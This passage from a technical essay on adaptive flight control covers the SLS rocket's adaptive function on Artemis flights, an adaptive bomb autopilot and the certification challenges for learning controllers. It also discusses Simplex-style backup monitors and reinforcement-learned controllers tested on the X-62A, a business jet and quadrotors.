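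The team also studied the equation's three terms separately. They used Lyapunov's method to prove that the error term and the leak drive a modified version of the system toward stability, and the designers then changed the flight algorithm to bring it closer to that version. No known method gave a proof for the spectral damper, so the team used describing functions, which approximate a nonlinear element by its response to a sine wave of a given size. This analysis showed how strongly the damper would react to oscillations at each frequency and helped the team find rare cases in which the error term and the damper worked against each other.

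The case for stability therefore lacks a single overall proof, and the designers accepted this knowingly. VanZwieten and colleagues write that they departed from the standard Lyapunov approach where necessary. They considered a "black box" with many adaptive gains hard to justify on a rocket carrying people, even if it performed better. Engineers can check a multiplier with fixed limits against ordinary gain margins, so the trade-off seems sensible. But much of the confidence in its stability then comes from the limits and the conventional controller, and less from a theory of adaptation.

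The remaining analyses tested whether the function helped. In detailed simulations, it increased the gain margin by an average of 5 decibels, a factor of about 1.8. The multiplier's lower limit of 0.5 caps its contribution at a factor of 2, so it used nearly all its authority. The team also wrote extreme cases, many designed to break the adaptive system, and the function consistently improved robustness in them. These cases are more informative than random launches, but they cover only failures that someone anticipated.

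The process took about a decade. Engineers spent about two years on the first design, one year on flight tests and two years on special analyses, then repeated the main checks for six more years as the model of the rocket changed.

### What the gain did on Artemis I

The first SLS lifted off without a crew on November 16, 2022, on the Artemis I mission. The adaptive function was active from liftoff until the main engines shut down. The gain, which VanZwieten and colleagues publish for all three axes, stayed within 10% of 1 for most of the ascent.

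The exception was in yaw, between 110 and 130 seconds after liftoff, as the two solid-fuel boosters burned out. They did not lose thrust at exactly the same rate, so the rocket tended to turn to one side. Engineers had expected the function to respond to this, and the gain stayed well within the range of their simulations.

The adaptive function was more active in roll than predicted after the boosters separated. The engineers attribute this to friction in the bearings on which the main engines swivel. Before launch, the control team had considered whether this friction could cause an oscillation but were not fully convinced that it would. The Space Shuttle had used the same engine and bearing design, and an extensive review of its flight data had found no such oscillation. When the engineers later added the friction to the pre-flight models, the models reproduced the extra roll activity.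 This was a small example of the kind of modeling error the function is designed to handle, although it did not need to do much in this case.

Artemis I almost certainly did not need adaptation. A 10% change in gain is less than 1 decibel, against a guideline of 6, and the conventional controller had handled the usual variations in simulation without help. The flight is therefore good evidence that the function does not interfere with a healthy rocket, which was one of its main requirements, but almost no evidence that it could save a failing one.

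SLS flew again on April 1, 2026, launching four astronauts around the Moon on Artemis II (NASA, 2026). The adaptive function had been part of the standard control system since 2012. NASA's early assessment found that the rocket put the Orion spacecraft accurately where it needed to be (NASA, 2026). That result reflects the whole guidance and control system, so it does not show how far the multiplier moved or whether it made any difference.

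### An adaptive autopilot for bombs

Boeing makes the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit with a guidance unit and movable tail fins that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. The company had a financial reason to try adaptive control, because a conventional autopilot needs accurate aerodynamic coefficients. Measuring them in wind tunnels costs 8 to 10 million dollars, according to Hovakimyan's lecture slides on adaptive control. Hovakimyan credits the Air Force's JDAM and X-36 programs with showing that such tests are unnecessary for this purpose.

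The autopilot adds an adaptive correction to the output of a fixed baseline controller. Suppose the designer believes that the bomb's turn rate x follows x' = x + u. A baseline command of −5x + 4r then gives the desired response to a guidance command r:

xm' = −4xm + 4r

Suppose the real bomb follows x' = 4x + u, which makes it less stable than the designer believes. The baseline controller alone then gives x' = −x + 4r. The bomb is still stable, but it eventually turns four times as fast as commanded and takes four times as long to settle as the model does. The adaptive part adds −kx to the command. The gain k starts at zero and follows the standard adaptive law for one unknown gain, so the Lyapunov proof for that law applies. At k = 3 the bomb matches the model exactly. If the designer was right about the bomb and nothing disturbs it, x stays equal to xm and the correction stays at zero.

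This design can work with less accurate data than a fixed controller, but it still needs some. The baseline has to keep the bomb under control while k is changing, and the designer has to know which way the fins turn it. "No wind tunnel" therefore means only that the design doesn't need precise coefficients. Simulation also uses up part of the saving. Hovakimyan's slides list drawbacks of these programs: the methods suited only slow changes, nobody could predict the response during adaptation, and choosing the adaptation rate took many expensive Monte Carlo runs. Hovakimyan was presenting L1 control as the solution and so had an interest in pointing out these drawbacks, but the list agrees with the experience on other aircraft.

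Boeing flight-tested the adaptive autopilot on guided munitions. The references in *Measures and LMIs for Adaptive Control Validation* (2020) include a 2006 conference paper by Kevin Wise of Boeing and colleagues, *Application and Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot on Precision Guided Munitions*. It is less clear whether the autopilot went into production. Annaswamy and Fradkov, following Wise, name JDAM as one of the platforms to which adaptive control made a "technology transition". But in the same sentence they name the X-36, a subscale research aircraft that never went into production, so the phrase need not mean production. JDAM kits have been mass-produced for decades, but that does not show how many of them, if any, contain the adaptive autopilot.

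### How a weapon changes the burden of proof

*Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles*, a 2020 talk by engineers at the missile maker Raytheon, argues that missiles suit adaptive control because each one flies only once and has to be cheap, and because a controller that tolerates errors in the model could reduce testing before production. The talk concentrates on direct adaptation because a missile has to respond too quickly to wait for parameter estimates.

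A short flight also makes drift less dangerous. With a steady disturbance of 1, the one-gain aircraft took about 20 minutes to become unstable. After one minute, roughly the time a bomb takes to fall from high altitude, its gain would have risen from 3 to only 6.7, well below the limit of 16.2. But a bomb has little time to recover from a poor initial response, so the lack of guarantees during adaptation matters more than it would on a long flight.

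The largest difference is that a manufacturer can test many copies of a weapon to destruction. If a customer accepts a 5% chance that the autopilot fails, 59 successful drops in a row under representative conditions are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than that. Showing a failure rate of no more than one in a million the same way would take about three million drops. Nobody can run that many tests on a rocket that had flown twice by April 2026, so NASA relied heavily on analysis and on limits to the adaptive function's authority.

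An uncrewed weapon can still kill the wrong people if it fails to separate safely from the aircraft that drops it, or if it misses and hits civilians or friendly troops. A 5% failure rate might be tolerable if failure means missing the target by a few dozen meters, but not if it means flying back toward the aircraft. Drop tests alone cannot provide enough evidence about the most dangerous failures.

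## What certification asks of a controller that changes in flight

NASA could approve the adaptive function on its own rocket, and armed forces approve their own weapons, but an airliner's manufacturer has to satisfy a civil aviation authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) reported that no authority had certified adaptive flight control software for commercial airspace as of January 2018. Jacklin had found none in 2008. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), an FAA-sponsored study, reported that no commercial aircraft used such a controller. These statements exclude gain scheduling, which authorities do approve. Probably no authority has certified adaptive flight control software since then, given that Europe's regulator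 was still consulting on detailed rules for machine learning in late 2025.

Wilkinson and colleagues list Boeing's production of JDAM, a guided bomb, among the military uses of adaptive control. That makes it more likely that the adaptive autopilot went beyond flight tests, but bombs do not need civil certification.

### From hazards to code

Authorities certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that the authority first establishes which regulations apply, and the manufacturer then proposes a means of compliance, which is a plan for satisfying them.

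The usual plan follows three industry guides. Engineers first assess safety (ARP-4761) by working out what could fail and how serious each failure would be. They turn the results into requirements for each system (ARP-4754A). Software developers then show that their code meets the requirements assigned to it (DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011). Manufacturers may propose another method, but Jacklin notes that nobody has defined one for software, so people generally treat DO-178C as compulsory.

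For a single system without a backup, certifiers often want a failure rate below one in a billion. If that means per flight hour, engineers would need about three billion failure-free hours to show it by testing alone. Much of the evidence therefore concerns how the developers worked. They write requirements, break them down into more detailed ones, trace the code back to those requirements, and test it against expected results written in advance. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise, which helps expose functions that no requirement calls for.

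Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the US airworthiness rules for large aircraft describe behavior that a test pilot can observe. For example, short-period oscillations must be heavily damped, and the aircraft must return close to its trimmed speed after a disturbance. The airworthiness regulations do not mention gain or phase margins, which engineers use to justify confidence that this behavior will continue if the real aircraft differs somewhat from their model. The regulations therefore do not prohibit an adaptive controller without such margins, but its designers need another way to justify the same confidence.

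### Behavior that depends on history

*Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a study for NASA by the companies Rockwell Collins and SIFT, traces the difficulty to the assumption in current certification processes that developers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behavior before it is used. *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (Rushby, 2009) observes that designers of adaptive systems deliberately leave some behavior unspecified because the controller will learn it in flight.

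A tester of the one-gain aircraft cannot write down the correct response to a gust without knowing what happened before it. If the gain starts at 3 and the air is calm for a minute, the gain is still 3, and the effect of a gust begins to die away at a rate of 2 per second. If a steady disturbance of 1 acts for that minute instead, the gain rises to about 6.7, and the effect of the same gust dies away at 5.7 per second.

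Ordinary controllers also have memory. The integral term in a PI controller, which certified autopilots use, depends on every past error. In a linear loop, the accumulated value does not affect stability, so one set of margins covers every flight. In the one-gain aircraft, the stored value is the gain itself, and the aircraft is stable at a gain of 16 but unstable at 17. Most of the L1 control law that flew on AirSTAR resembles an ordinary controller because its stored values do not affect stability.

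Most adaptive controllers always produce the same output from the same starting state and inputs, as Jacklin (2006) points out in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, so critics are often wrong to call them nondeterministic. The environment these controllers learn from is what varies unpredictably. Wilkinson and colleagues agree that the controller they studied is deterministic, as long as the starting state includes its learned parameters.

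Those parameters make the number of possible tests enormous. In a simple test plan, engineers choose a few values for each parameter and simulate every combination. Three parameters with five values each need 125 runs. (Jacklin's paper gives 243, which is 3⁵ instead of 5³.) The second-generation network on NASA's F-15 had 23 weights, so testing five values of each would require about 12 million billion runs at each flight condition. At a thousand runs per second, that would take about 380,000 years.

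Monte Carlo simulation, which NASA used for SLS, avoids this explosion because the number of random runs needed does not depend on the number of parameters. But the result holds only for the distribution that engineers sampled, and they do not know how often each combination of weights will occur in real flights.

Adaptation also interferes with redundancy. For a critical function, developers may write two different programs that do the same job and compare their outputs. Jacklin warns that two adaptive programs could reach the same end state in different ways, so comparing them before they reach it would be meaningless. In Lavretsky's example with two adapted gains, the programs could settle on different pairs with the same correct sum. Their outputs would agree under a constant command but disagree as soon as the pilot changed it, even though neither program had failed.

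### Correct software and an unstable aircraft

Most of the software standard, DO-178B, causes no special trouble for adaptive control. Jacklin divided it into 25 topics and marked six as harder to satisfy: the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the certification plan and the development records. The development records are a problem partly because engineers tend to tune controllers by trial and error in simulation and rarely document what did not work. Some developers argue that existing methods can satisfy every item in the standard.

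An aircraft may be unsafe even if its software correctly implements every requirement. The adaptive law k' = x² takes only a few lines of code, and a programmer could implement it perfectly, trace each line to a requirement and test every line. The gain would still drift past 16.2 after about 20 minutes of steady disturbance, and the aircraft would become unstable.

Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) argue in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software* that developers could verify a neural network's software to level A, the strictest level of DO-178B, because the program that applies the network's weights is fixed. But without evidence about what the network has learned, nobody would know how it would fly the aircraft. Rushby (2008) therefore considers it unproductive, in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, to treat a neural network as just another way to implement software.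 In Rushby's view, DO-178B is about correctness, and safety depends on the earlier work that produced the requirements.

Wilkinson and colleagues similarly think that the main problem is writing complete and correct requirements for the whole system, and that authorities could handle adaptive controllers without major changes to the regulations.

### Simulation or proof

Nguyen lists five gaps in certification: design requirements, stability analysis, standard high-fidelity simulations, tools for checking the controller in flight, and an accepted certification plan. The list comes from Jacklin's paper of ten years earlier, so NASA researchers were still seeing much the same gaps. Jacklin notes that the FAA and its designated engineers have to judge whether a developer's evidence is adequate without an approved adaptive controller to compare it with. That is part of what makes it difficult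 to approve a first one.

The studies disagree more about remedies. Jacklin expects simulation to provide much of the evidence and thinks Lyapunov proofs may never be enough for certification. The proofs require equations for the plant, which damage can change, and they don't show how quickly the controller will learn. Jacklin adds that most engineers do not easily understand these proofs, so an official may give them little weight.

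Wilkinson and colleagues rely more on analysis because they consider the difficulty of testing "insuperable unless guided by analysis". They want engineers to express requirements mathematically and check them with formal methods, in which software constructs a proof or searches systematically for a counterexample. DO-178C has a supplement on these methods.

They propose five objectives for a flight controller that adapts only after a trigger, such as a detected failure. Engineers should show during development that the adaptation is stable and converges, and the aircraft should keep checking this in flight. The adaptation should control the aircraft only when appropriate, and switching it on or off should not cause a dangerous jolt. It should also neither learn from noise nor drift when its signals contain too little information, the problem Rohrs and Åström debated. They suggest that L1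 control could meet the stability objective, accepting its developers' claim that fast adaptation does not reduce robustness.

They also want to confine each learned parameter to a verified range, with a fallback if it leaves that range. But they concede that this may be infeasible for a controller that reorganizes itself after severe damage, because engineers may be unable to establish either the range or a safe fallback. All the evidence would then have to come from analysis done before the aircraft entered service. This is a serious concession, because adaptation has the most to offer after severe damage.

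In ordinary testing, engineers group inputs that the software treats alike, so that one test can represent many. They need to group the possible learned states in the same way and measure how much of that space a set of tests has covered, but no method existed for either. The grouping is easy for the one-gain aircraft, because the only boundaries are at gains of 1 and 16.2, but for the F-15's network engineers would have to find the boundary in 23 dimensions.

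Nguyen recommends using as few adaptive parameters as possible, removing sources of randomness and relying on proven methods elsewhere. The SLS multiplier comes close to this. Jacklin also suggests giving the controller a narrower role, and cites a Garmin autopilot on Cirrus light aircraft that can level the wings from 75 degrees of bank when the pilot presses a button. The FAA could approve it as a pilot's aid, under less demanding rules than those for an automatic flight controller. This approach would work for an adaptive controller only if the pilot had time to decide to use it.

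### Substitutes for gain and phase margins

Jacklin considers gain and phase margins meaningless for a controller that keeps changing its gains. In 2009 NASA researchers proposed other metrics for stability, transient response, steady-state error and limits on the controls. Nguyen wanted these metrics to be validated in simulations and flight tests and to be simple enough for practicing engineers to adopt.

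The time-delay margin is a practical candidate, because engineers can add delay to any control loop until it becomes unstable. The AirSTAR team did this in flight. In an adaptive loop, however, the measured margin depends on what the pilot is doing.

Take the model-reference controller with a = 1 and m = 4, whose ideal gain is 5, and let the pilot hold a steady roll rate X. For small deviations from this steady roll, the loop has the transfer function

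(5s + gX²)/(s(s − 1))

where g is the speed of adaptation. The loop returns a wave at full size at the frequency ω given by

ω² = 12 + √(144 + g²X⁴)

The phase margin at that frequency, in radians, is arctan(ω) + arctan(5ω/(gX²)) − π/2. Dividing it by ω gives the time-delay margin:

| Steady roll rate X | Delay margin, g = 2 | Delay margin, g = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 ms | 280 ms |
| 2 | 210 ms | 46 ms |
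| 4 | 98 ms | 12 ms |
| 10 | 19 ms | 2 ms |

A certifier would need the smallest delay margin over every permitted command, because testing this aircraft only in level flight could overstate its robustness. An engineer would measure a margin of 280 milliseconds in level flight, but with a delay of 50 milliseconds, the controller with g = 20 would be unstable in a steady roll at 2 degrees per second. With g = 2, normalization, which divides the adaptation rate by 1 + x², keeps the margin above 260 milliseconds at every steady roll rate. That margin still covers only small deviations, so engineers would have to test violent maneuvers separately.

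A guided search can find bad cases faster than random simulation. NASA's RASCLE tool, which Jacklin describes, changes the uncertain parameters in whichever direction reduces stability fastest. This is a good way to find an instability, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

Engineers can also measure margins during flight. On the X-38, a prototype crew return vehicle, they added small test signals to the elevator and rudder commands and calculated the margins from the response. The results agreed well with simulation. With an adaptive controller, such a measurement would apply only to the gains at that moment, so engineers would have to repeat it as the gains changed.

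Formal proof can cover every case within its assumptions. In *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Tiwari (2010) used it to verify a direct model-reference controller for flight in adverse conditions. Tiwari wrote the assumptions and guarantees as templates with unknown coefficients, then used a program to search for coefficients that made the guarantee hold in every case. The most useful result such a method could give, described by Rushby, is a proof that the aircraft is safe whatever values the controller learns, so that learning affects only performance. But a computer-checked proof still depends on the equations it starts from. A proof checker would have accepted the proofs that Rohrs challenged, because their algebra was correct and only the plant model was incomplete.

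### The case for safety cases

Standards such as DO-178C mostly specify what evidence developers must produce and leave implicit why that evidence should show that an aircraft is safe. In a safety case, the developer makes a claim about safety, presents evidence, and argues explicitly that the evidence supports the claim, and an independent assessor judges the result. Rushby argues that standards work well in conservative fields, where they can incorporate lessons from earlier systems, and less well where designs change faster than experience accumulates. Civil aviation has no service experience with adaptive flight control for a standard to draw on.

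Alexander and colleagues sketch two such arguments for adaptive control. One is that the adaptive aircraft is at least as safe as a conventional one. It must behave essentially like the conventional aircraft in normal flight and in abnormal conditions that a conventional controller can handle, and it must remain safe in some conditions that a conventional controller cannot handle. Its emergency behavior must not add risk at other times.

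This structure makes clear which results would defeat the argument. On Artemis I, the SLS multiplier stayed close to 1 for most of the ascent, which supports the claim about normal flight. The F-15's first direct adaptive network would not have met the claim about abnormal conditions, because one of the two test pilots rated the roll handling worse with it than without it.

The other argument is that the developer has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This requires showing that nothing except adaptation could provide the same benefit. In a later talk, Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, doubts that it would succeed for damaged aircraft. Supporters of adaptive control often cite the DC-10 that lost its hydraulics near Sioux City, whose crew steered with engine thrust, and a Boeing 737 whose rudder moved to its limit near Pittsburgh. Rushby thinks a better-designed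 aircraft would be the preferable solution in both cases. (Rushby's list of motives for adaptive control ends with "lifetime employment for control engineers".)

Rushby also considers it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage. A broken control surface might have come off cleanly or might be flapping in the airflow, and a proof for one case would not cover the other. The developer could then certify the controller only for an undamaged aircraft and offer simulations as weak evidence of how it would handle a damaged one. Rushby sees more promise in using adaptation to improve trim and reduce the number of gain tables, with a conventional controller ready to take over.

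The main objection to safety cases is that a flawed argument can still be convincing, especially if it is long. Rushby accepts this, and reports that John Knight of the University of Virginia found flaws in several example cases. A prescriptive standard at least sets a minimum level of quality. Jacklin similarly doubts that following every best practice proves a system safe, but adds that software developed under DO-178B could also be unsafe.

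A reasonable premise can be dangerous. In 1997, monitoring software on an American Airlines Airbus A300 reset the flight displays because it classed the indicated roll rate, more than 40 degrees per second, as implausible. The reading was correct, and the pilots lost their instruments while trying to recover from a major upset. An assessor reading a safety case might easily have accepted the premise that an airliner does not roll that fast.

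Rushby proposes using software to check the parts of the argument that are pure logic. The developer writes the design and its assumptions formally, and the tool confirms the claim only if the assumptions are sufficient. Rushby tried this on two computers that check each other's outputs. The tool could not confirm that the pair was safe until Rushby added three assumptions, including that two faulty computers never produce the same wrong output. Such a tool cannot check whether an assumption is true, but using it can force developers to state the assumption. In the Rohrs example, they would have had to state that they knew the plant's relative degree, and an assessor could have asked how they knew.

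### Europe's proposed rules for learning systems

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has begun to write rules for machine learning in aviation, and published a proposal on November 10, 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that EASA will add reinforcement learning later. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA asks for evidence that an AI-based system works safely within a declared operational domain, including robustness tests, performance monitoring and configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use). A network that stops learning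 before approval could meet these demands fairly well. A controller that keeps learning in service would be harder to approve, because its parameters would soon differ from those the developer had tested. The developer would probably have to show that every set of parameters the controller could reach was safe.

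## Backup controllers and reinforcement-learned flight control

Engineers may never be able to show that a learning controller is safe with every set of parameters it could reach. They can instead leave that controller unverified, verify a simpler one, and make sure the simpler one takes over in time. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed this idea as the Simplex architecture, a concrete version of the "safety nets" that Rohrs and colleagues left unspecified. The US Air Force relies on a similar approach when neural networks fly its X-62A test aircraft.

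### Switching in time

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) describes a system in which an unverified controller of any complexity flies the aircraft in normal conditions. A verified backup controller stands by, which performs less well but keeps the aircraft safe. A run-time monitor, which engineers must also verify, switches to the backup before the aircraft reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

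Engineers find the recoverable states with a Lyapunov function, the same stand-in for energy as in the stability proofs. The usual choice is V = xᵀPx, where x is the deviation of the aircraft's state from equilibrium and P is a positive-definite matrix. If V always falls under the backup's control wherever V ≤ 1, an aircraft that starts in that region stays in it while the backup is flying. The region is an ellipsoid, and engineers choose P so that it fits inside the aircraft's limits. (For a limit of the form aᵀx ≤ 1, it fits if aᵀP⁻¹a ≤ 1.) The monitor switches to the backup when V reaches a threshold below 1 and is still rising.

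For a small example, take an aircraft whose roll rate x, in degrees per second, grows when left alone, and whose control u cannot exceed 10 in either direction:

x' = x + u

The backup uses u = −5x until it reaches that limit. With V = x²,

V' = −8x² if |x| is at most 2
V' = 2|x|(|x| − 10) if |x| is above 2

V' is negative for every nonzero roll rate below 10, so the backup can recover from any of them. Above 10, even full deflection cannot stop the roll from growing.

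Switching takes time, however, and the unverified controller might hold full deflection in the wrong direction until the switch is complete. If the switch takes T seconds, the monitor has to start it before the roll rate passes 20e^(−T) − 10.

| Switching delay | Roll rate at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 |
| 0.1 s | 8.1 |
| 0.3 s | 4.8 |
| 0.5 s | 2.1 |
| 0.7 s | no safe value |

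A monitor that samples the state at intervals has a similar problem, because the aircraft keeps moving between samples. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) uses proofs similar to Lyapunov's to find the recoverable region. Its monitor checks at every time step whether the aircraft could reach an unrecoverable state.

Recovery can also be slow. The backup in the example needs 1.4 seconds to bring the roll rate down from 8.1 to 2 degrees per second, but 4.4 seconds if the roll rate starts at 9.9. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out that existing methods for designing backups set no deadline for this correction.

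*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapted the scheme to neural controllers, including those trained by reinforcement learning. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a study by a group that included Airbus, Boeing and the FAA, concluded that Simplex monitoring could keep aircraft adequately safe if it catches bad behavior quickly enough. However, the group expected the first certified machine-learning systems to stop learning before they enter service.

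### A backup for a different aircraft

Suppose damage halves the effectiveness of the controls in the example. Full deflection can now hold a roll rate of only 5 degrees per second, but a monitor designed for the intact aircraft, with a delay of 0.1 seconds, still switches to the backup only at 8.1 degrees per second. The backup then applies full deflection, and the roll rate keeps growing. The monitor and the backup both work as designed, but engineers verified them for the undamaged aircraft.

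Rushby compares the monitored boundary to a guardrail. An adaptive controller can help a damaged aircraft only if the guardrail is removed, and something has to decide when to remove it. Rushby thinks that nobody could certify an automatic mechanism for this, and that pilots would never use a manual one.

One reply is to design for the damage from the start. If the effectiveness might halve at any moment, the monitor in the example has to act at 3.6 degrees per second. The unverified controller then loses more than half its room to maneuver on every flight, to cover damage most aircraft never suffer.

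Wang and colleagues accept that damage can invalidate the original region, so they add a second monitor, which compares the aircraft's motion with what the model predicts from the commands actually sent. If the difference is larger than ordinary modeling errors could explain, the system switches to the backup, even if the aircraft is still well inside the region. The backup is designed to tolerate damage, and one version is an L1 adaptive controller. A theorem bounds how far the damaged aircraft can stray from an ideal model, and engineers shrink the region by that distance. In 5,000 simulations of an aircraft's pitch motion, a failure tripled the unknown disturbances, and the monitor detected the failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of runs.

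This works only for some kinds of damage. The designer must know in advance how large the unknown effects can be and how fast they can grow with the aircraft's motion. Wang and colleagues also assume that no sensor or actuator fails, which excludes a jammed control surface like the one NASA simulated on the F-15. Engineers also still have to verify the adaptive backup, which may be manageable if it is mostly linear, as the L1 controller on AirSTAR was.

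Rushby also concludes that damaged aircraft would need a verified adaptive controller, and suggests a two-part argument for its stability. If the adaptation stays small, the conventional part of the controller keeps the aircraft stable, and if the conventional part works well, the adaptation stays small. A monitor could enforce the limit on adaptation, and the crew could switch the limit off as a last resort, but the stability argument would then lose its basis.

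Rushby sees more promise in using backup controllers on undamaged aircraft. The backups would only have to make the aircraft safe, not pleasant to fly, so a manufacturer might need far fewer sets of gains than the 30 or so that a conventional aircraft can have.

### Neural networks in a fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control systems. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flights in December 2022 on which software agents fought simulated opponents, some at long range and some in dogfights. The agents had learned in simulation how to maneuver against an opponent without leaving the assigned airspace. The X-62A can imitate other aircraft, but on these flights it handled like an ordinary F-16. The flights therefore tested learned tactics more than adaptation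 to an aircraft with uncertain dynamics.

Reinforcement learning produced at least part of this behavior. Shield AI, one of the companies involved, says in *Autonomy for the World* that it used reinforcement learning "where appropriate", so other methods may have produced other parts of the agents.

The learning seems to have happened only on the ground. Engineers trained the agents, flew them, updated them with the flight data and flew the new versions within hours. Neither Edwards AFB nor Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, describes any updating during a flight, though neither states outright that the networks' weights stayed fixed.

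In 2023 the agents flew against a crewed F-16. Kohler counts 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. A civil manufacturer would have to trace and test every change. The Air Force could move faster because its case for safety did not depend on the agents. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilizes the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. The core dates from the late 1990s, and the school left it unchanged when it installed the new computers. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but said that every flight was low-risk, meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally.

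This is close to Simplex, except that the final backup is a person. It also avoids the damaged-aircraft problem because the F-16 is undamaged, as NASA's F-15 was when its conventional control laws served as the fallback.

Monitoring one aircraft's limits does not by itself prevent a collision. In the nose-to-nose passes, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, which left a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a wrong turn. The team had worked up to these passes through defensive maneuvers.

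The safety pilots never had to disconnect the agents during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the agents may still have approached a limit, because the automatic trips worked independently of the pilots' switch. Neither official account reports how often the trips intervened. For the December 2022 flights, a statement quoted by the Australian trade magazine ADBR mentions some differences from the simulations but no major problems. Breaking Defense reported that officials, citing national security, also withheld the agents' win-loss record. The public evidence is therefore better for the monitoring system than for the networks.

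*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the X-62A tests had left out real-world sensors and uncooperative opponents. Tests in April 2026 began to address the lack of sensors. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that an agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft, and that engineers tested additional rules to keep agents within limits set by the user. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights.

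Another recent project used billions of simulated missions to train an agent to evade missiles. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the project also included software to measure how closely the agent's behavior in flight matched its behavior in simulation. This software could give a warning before the aircraft neared a physical limit, though an agent can still be wrong when it behaves exactly as it did in simulation.

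### Learning in the air on a business jet

In 2022 and 2023, a controller that learned during flight was tested on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. Engineers from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology gave it no model of the aircraft, and after each trial they erased everything it had learned. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz et al., 2024) explains the method. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the computer moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and estimated how small control movements changed the aircraft's motion. It then used reinforcement learning to estimate a combined measure of future tracking errors and control effort, and chose commands that would reduce it. The controller used no neural network. Its estimate was a quadratic function of the aircraft's state, which made the learned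 parameters fairly easy to interpret.

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 36 trials and marks seven as failures. Five of the failures were among the first ten trials, in which the controller learned in separate stages and then stopped learning. In two of those failures, the controller estimated the elevator's effect with the wrong sign. The stability proof for a single gain assumes that the designer knows this sign. Any designer of a business jet does know it, so making the controller learn it added a risk for little benefit.

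After that, engineers let the learning continue throughout each trial, and 24 of 26 trials succeeded. In both failures, the pilots extended the flaps to 40 degrees while the controller was flying. When they selected that setting beforehand, the controller worked, with slight oscillations. Extending the flaps only to 15 degrees in flight caused no trouble the three times pilots did it.

These results are unusually informative because Konatala and colleagues published every trial, including the bad ones. Their standard of success was lenient, as they counted two trials with an "oscillatory response" as successes. The controller handled only one axis at a time and followed automatic commands instead of a pilot's. They did not test it against requirements for turbulence, engine failure or handling qualities. They also found that it tracked better when they adjusted one of its settings according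 to dynamic pressure, which is a small gain schedule.

The X-62A has also carried an adaptive controller. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes this controller, SAFE, which combines parameter identification with machine learning.

### One network for many drones

Quadrotors, small drones with four propellers, are cheap enough to crash, so researchers try riskier methods on them. Most learned controllers for quadrotors stay fixed in flight, according to *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026). The neural network in *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) also has fixed weights, but it has a memory that changes in flight and lets it adapt.

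The researchers generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes, thrusts and motor delays, and used reinforcement learning to train a separate "teacher" network to fly each one. The reward decreased with distance from the target, orientation error and abrupt changes in the motor commands. Each step of continued flight added 1.5 points, and leaving the permitted range subtracted 100. All 1,000 training runs succeeded, and together they took about 34 hours on a laptop.

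Eschmann and colleagues then trained a single "student" network to imitate all the teachers. The student had only 2,084 parameters and received no information about which quadrotor it was flying. It had to infer this from how the drone responded to its commands, and it stored the result in 16 memory values. They showed that a linear formula could estimate the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from those values, explaining about 95% of the variation. The network had learned something like indirect adaptation, although nobody had programmed an estimator into it.

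The same network flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. Its tracking error averaged 20 centimeters on a 5.5-second figure-eight course. On one small drone the error was 19 centimeters, compared with 17 for a network trained only for that drone. Outdoor tests included winds of 7 meters per second with gusts of 10. Indoors, the researchers hit a hovering drone hard enough to tilt it by more than 90 degrees, and it recovered after losing some height. They also replaced up to three of a drone's two-bladed propellers with three-bladed ones. The drone stayed under control, although training had never included mismatched propellers.

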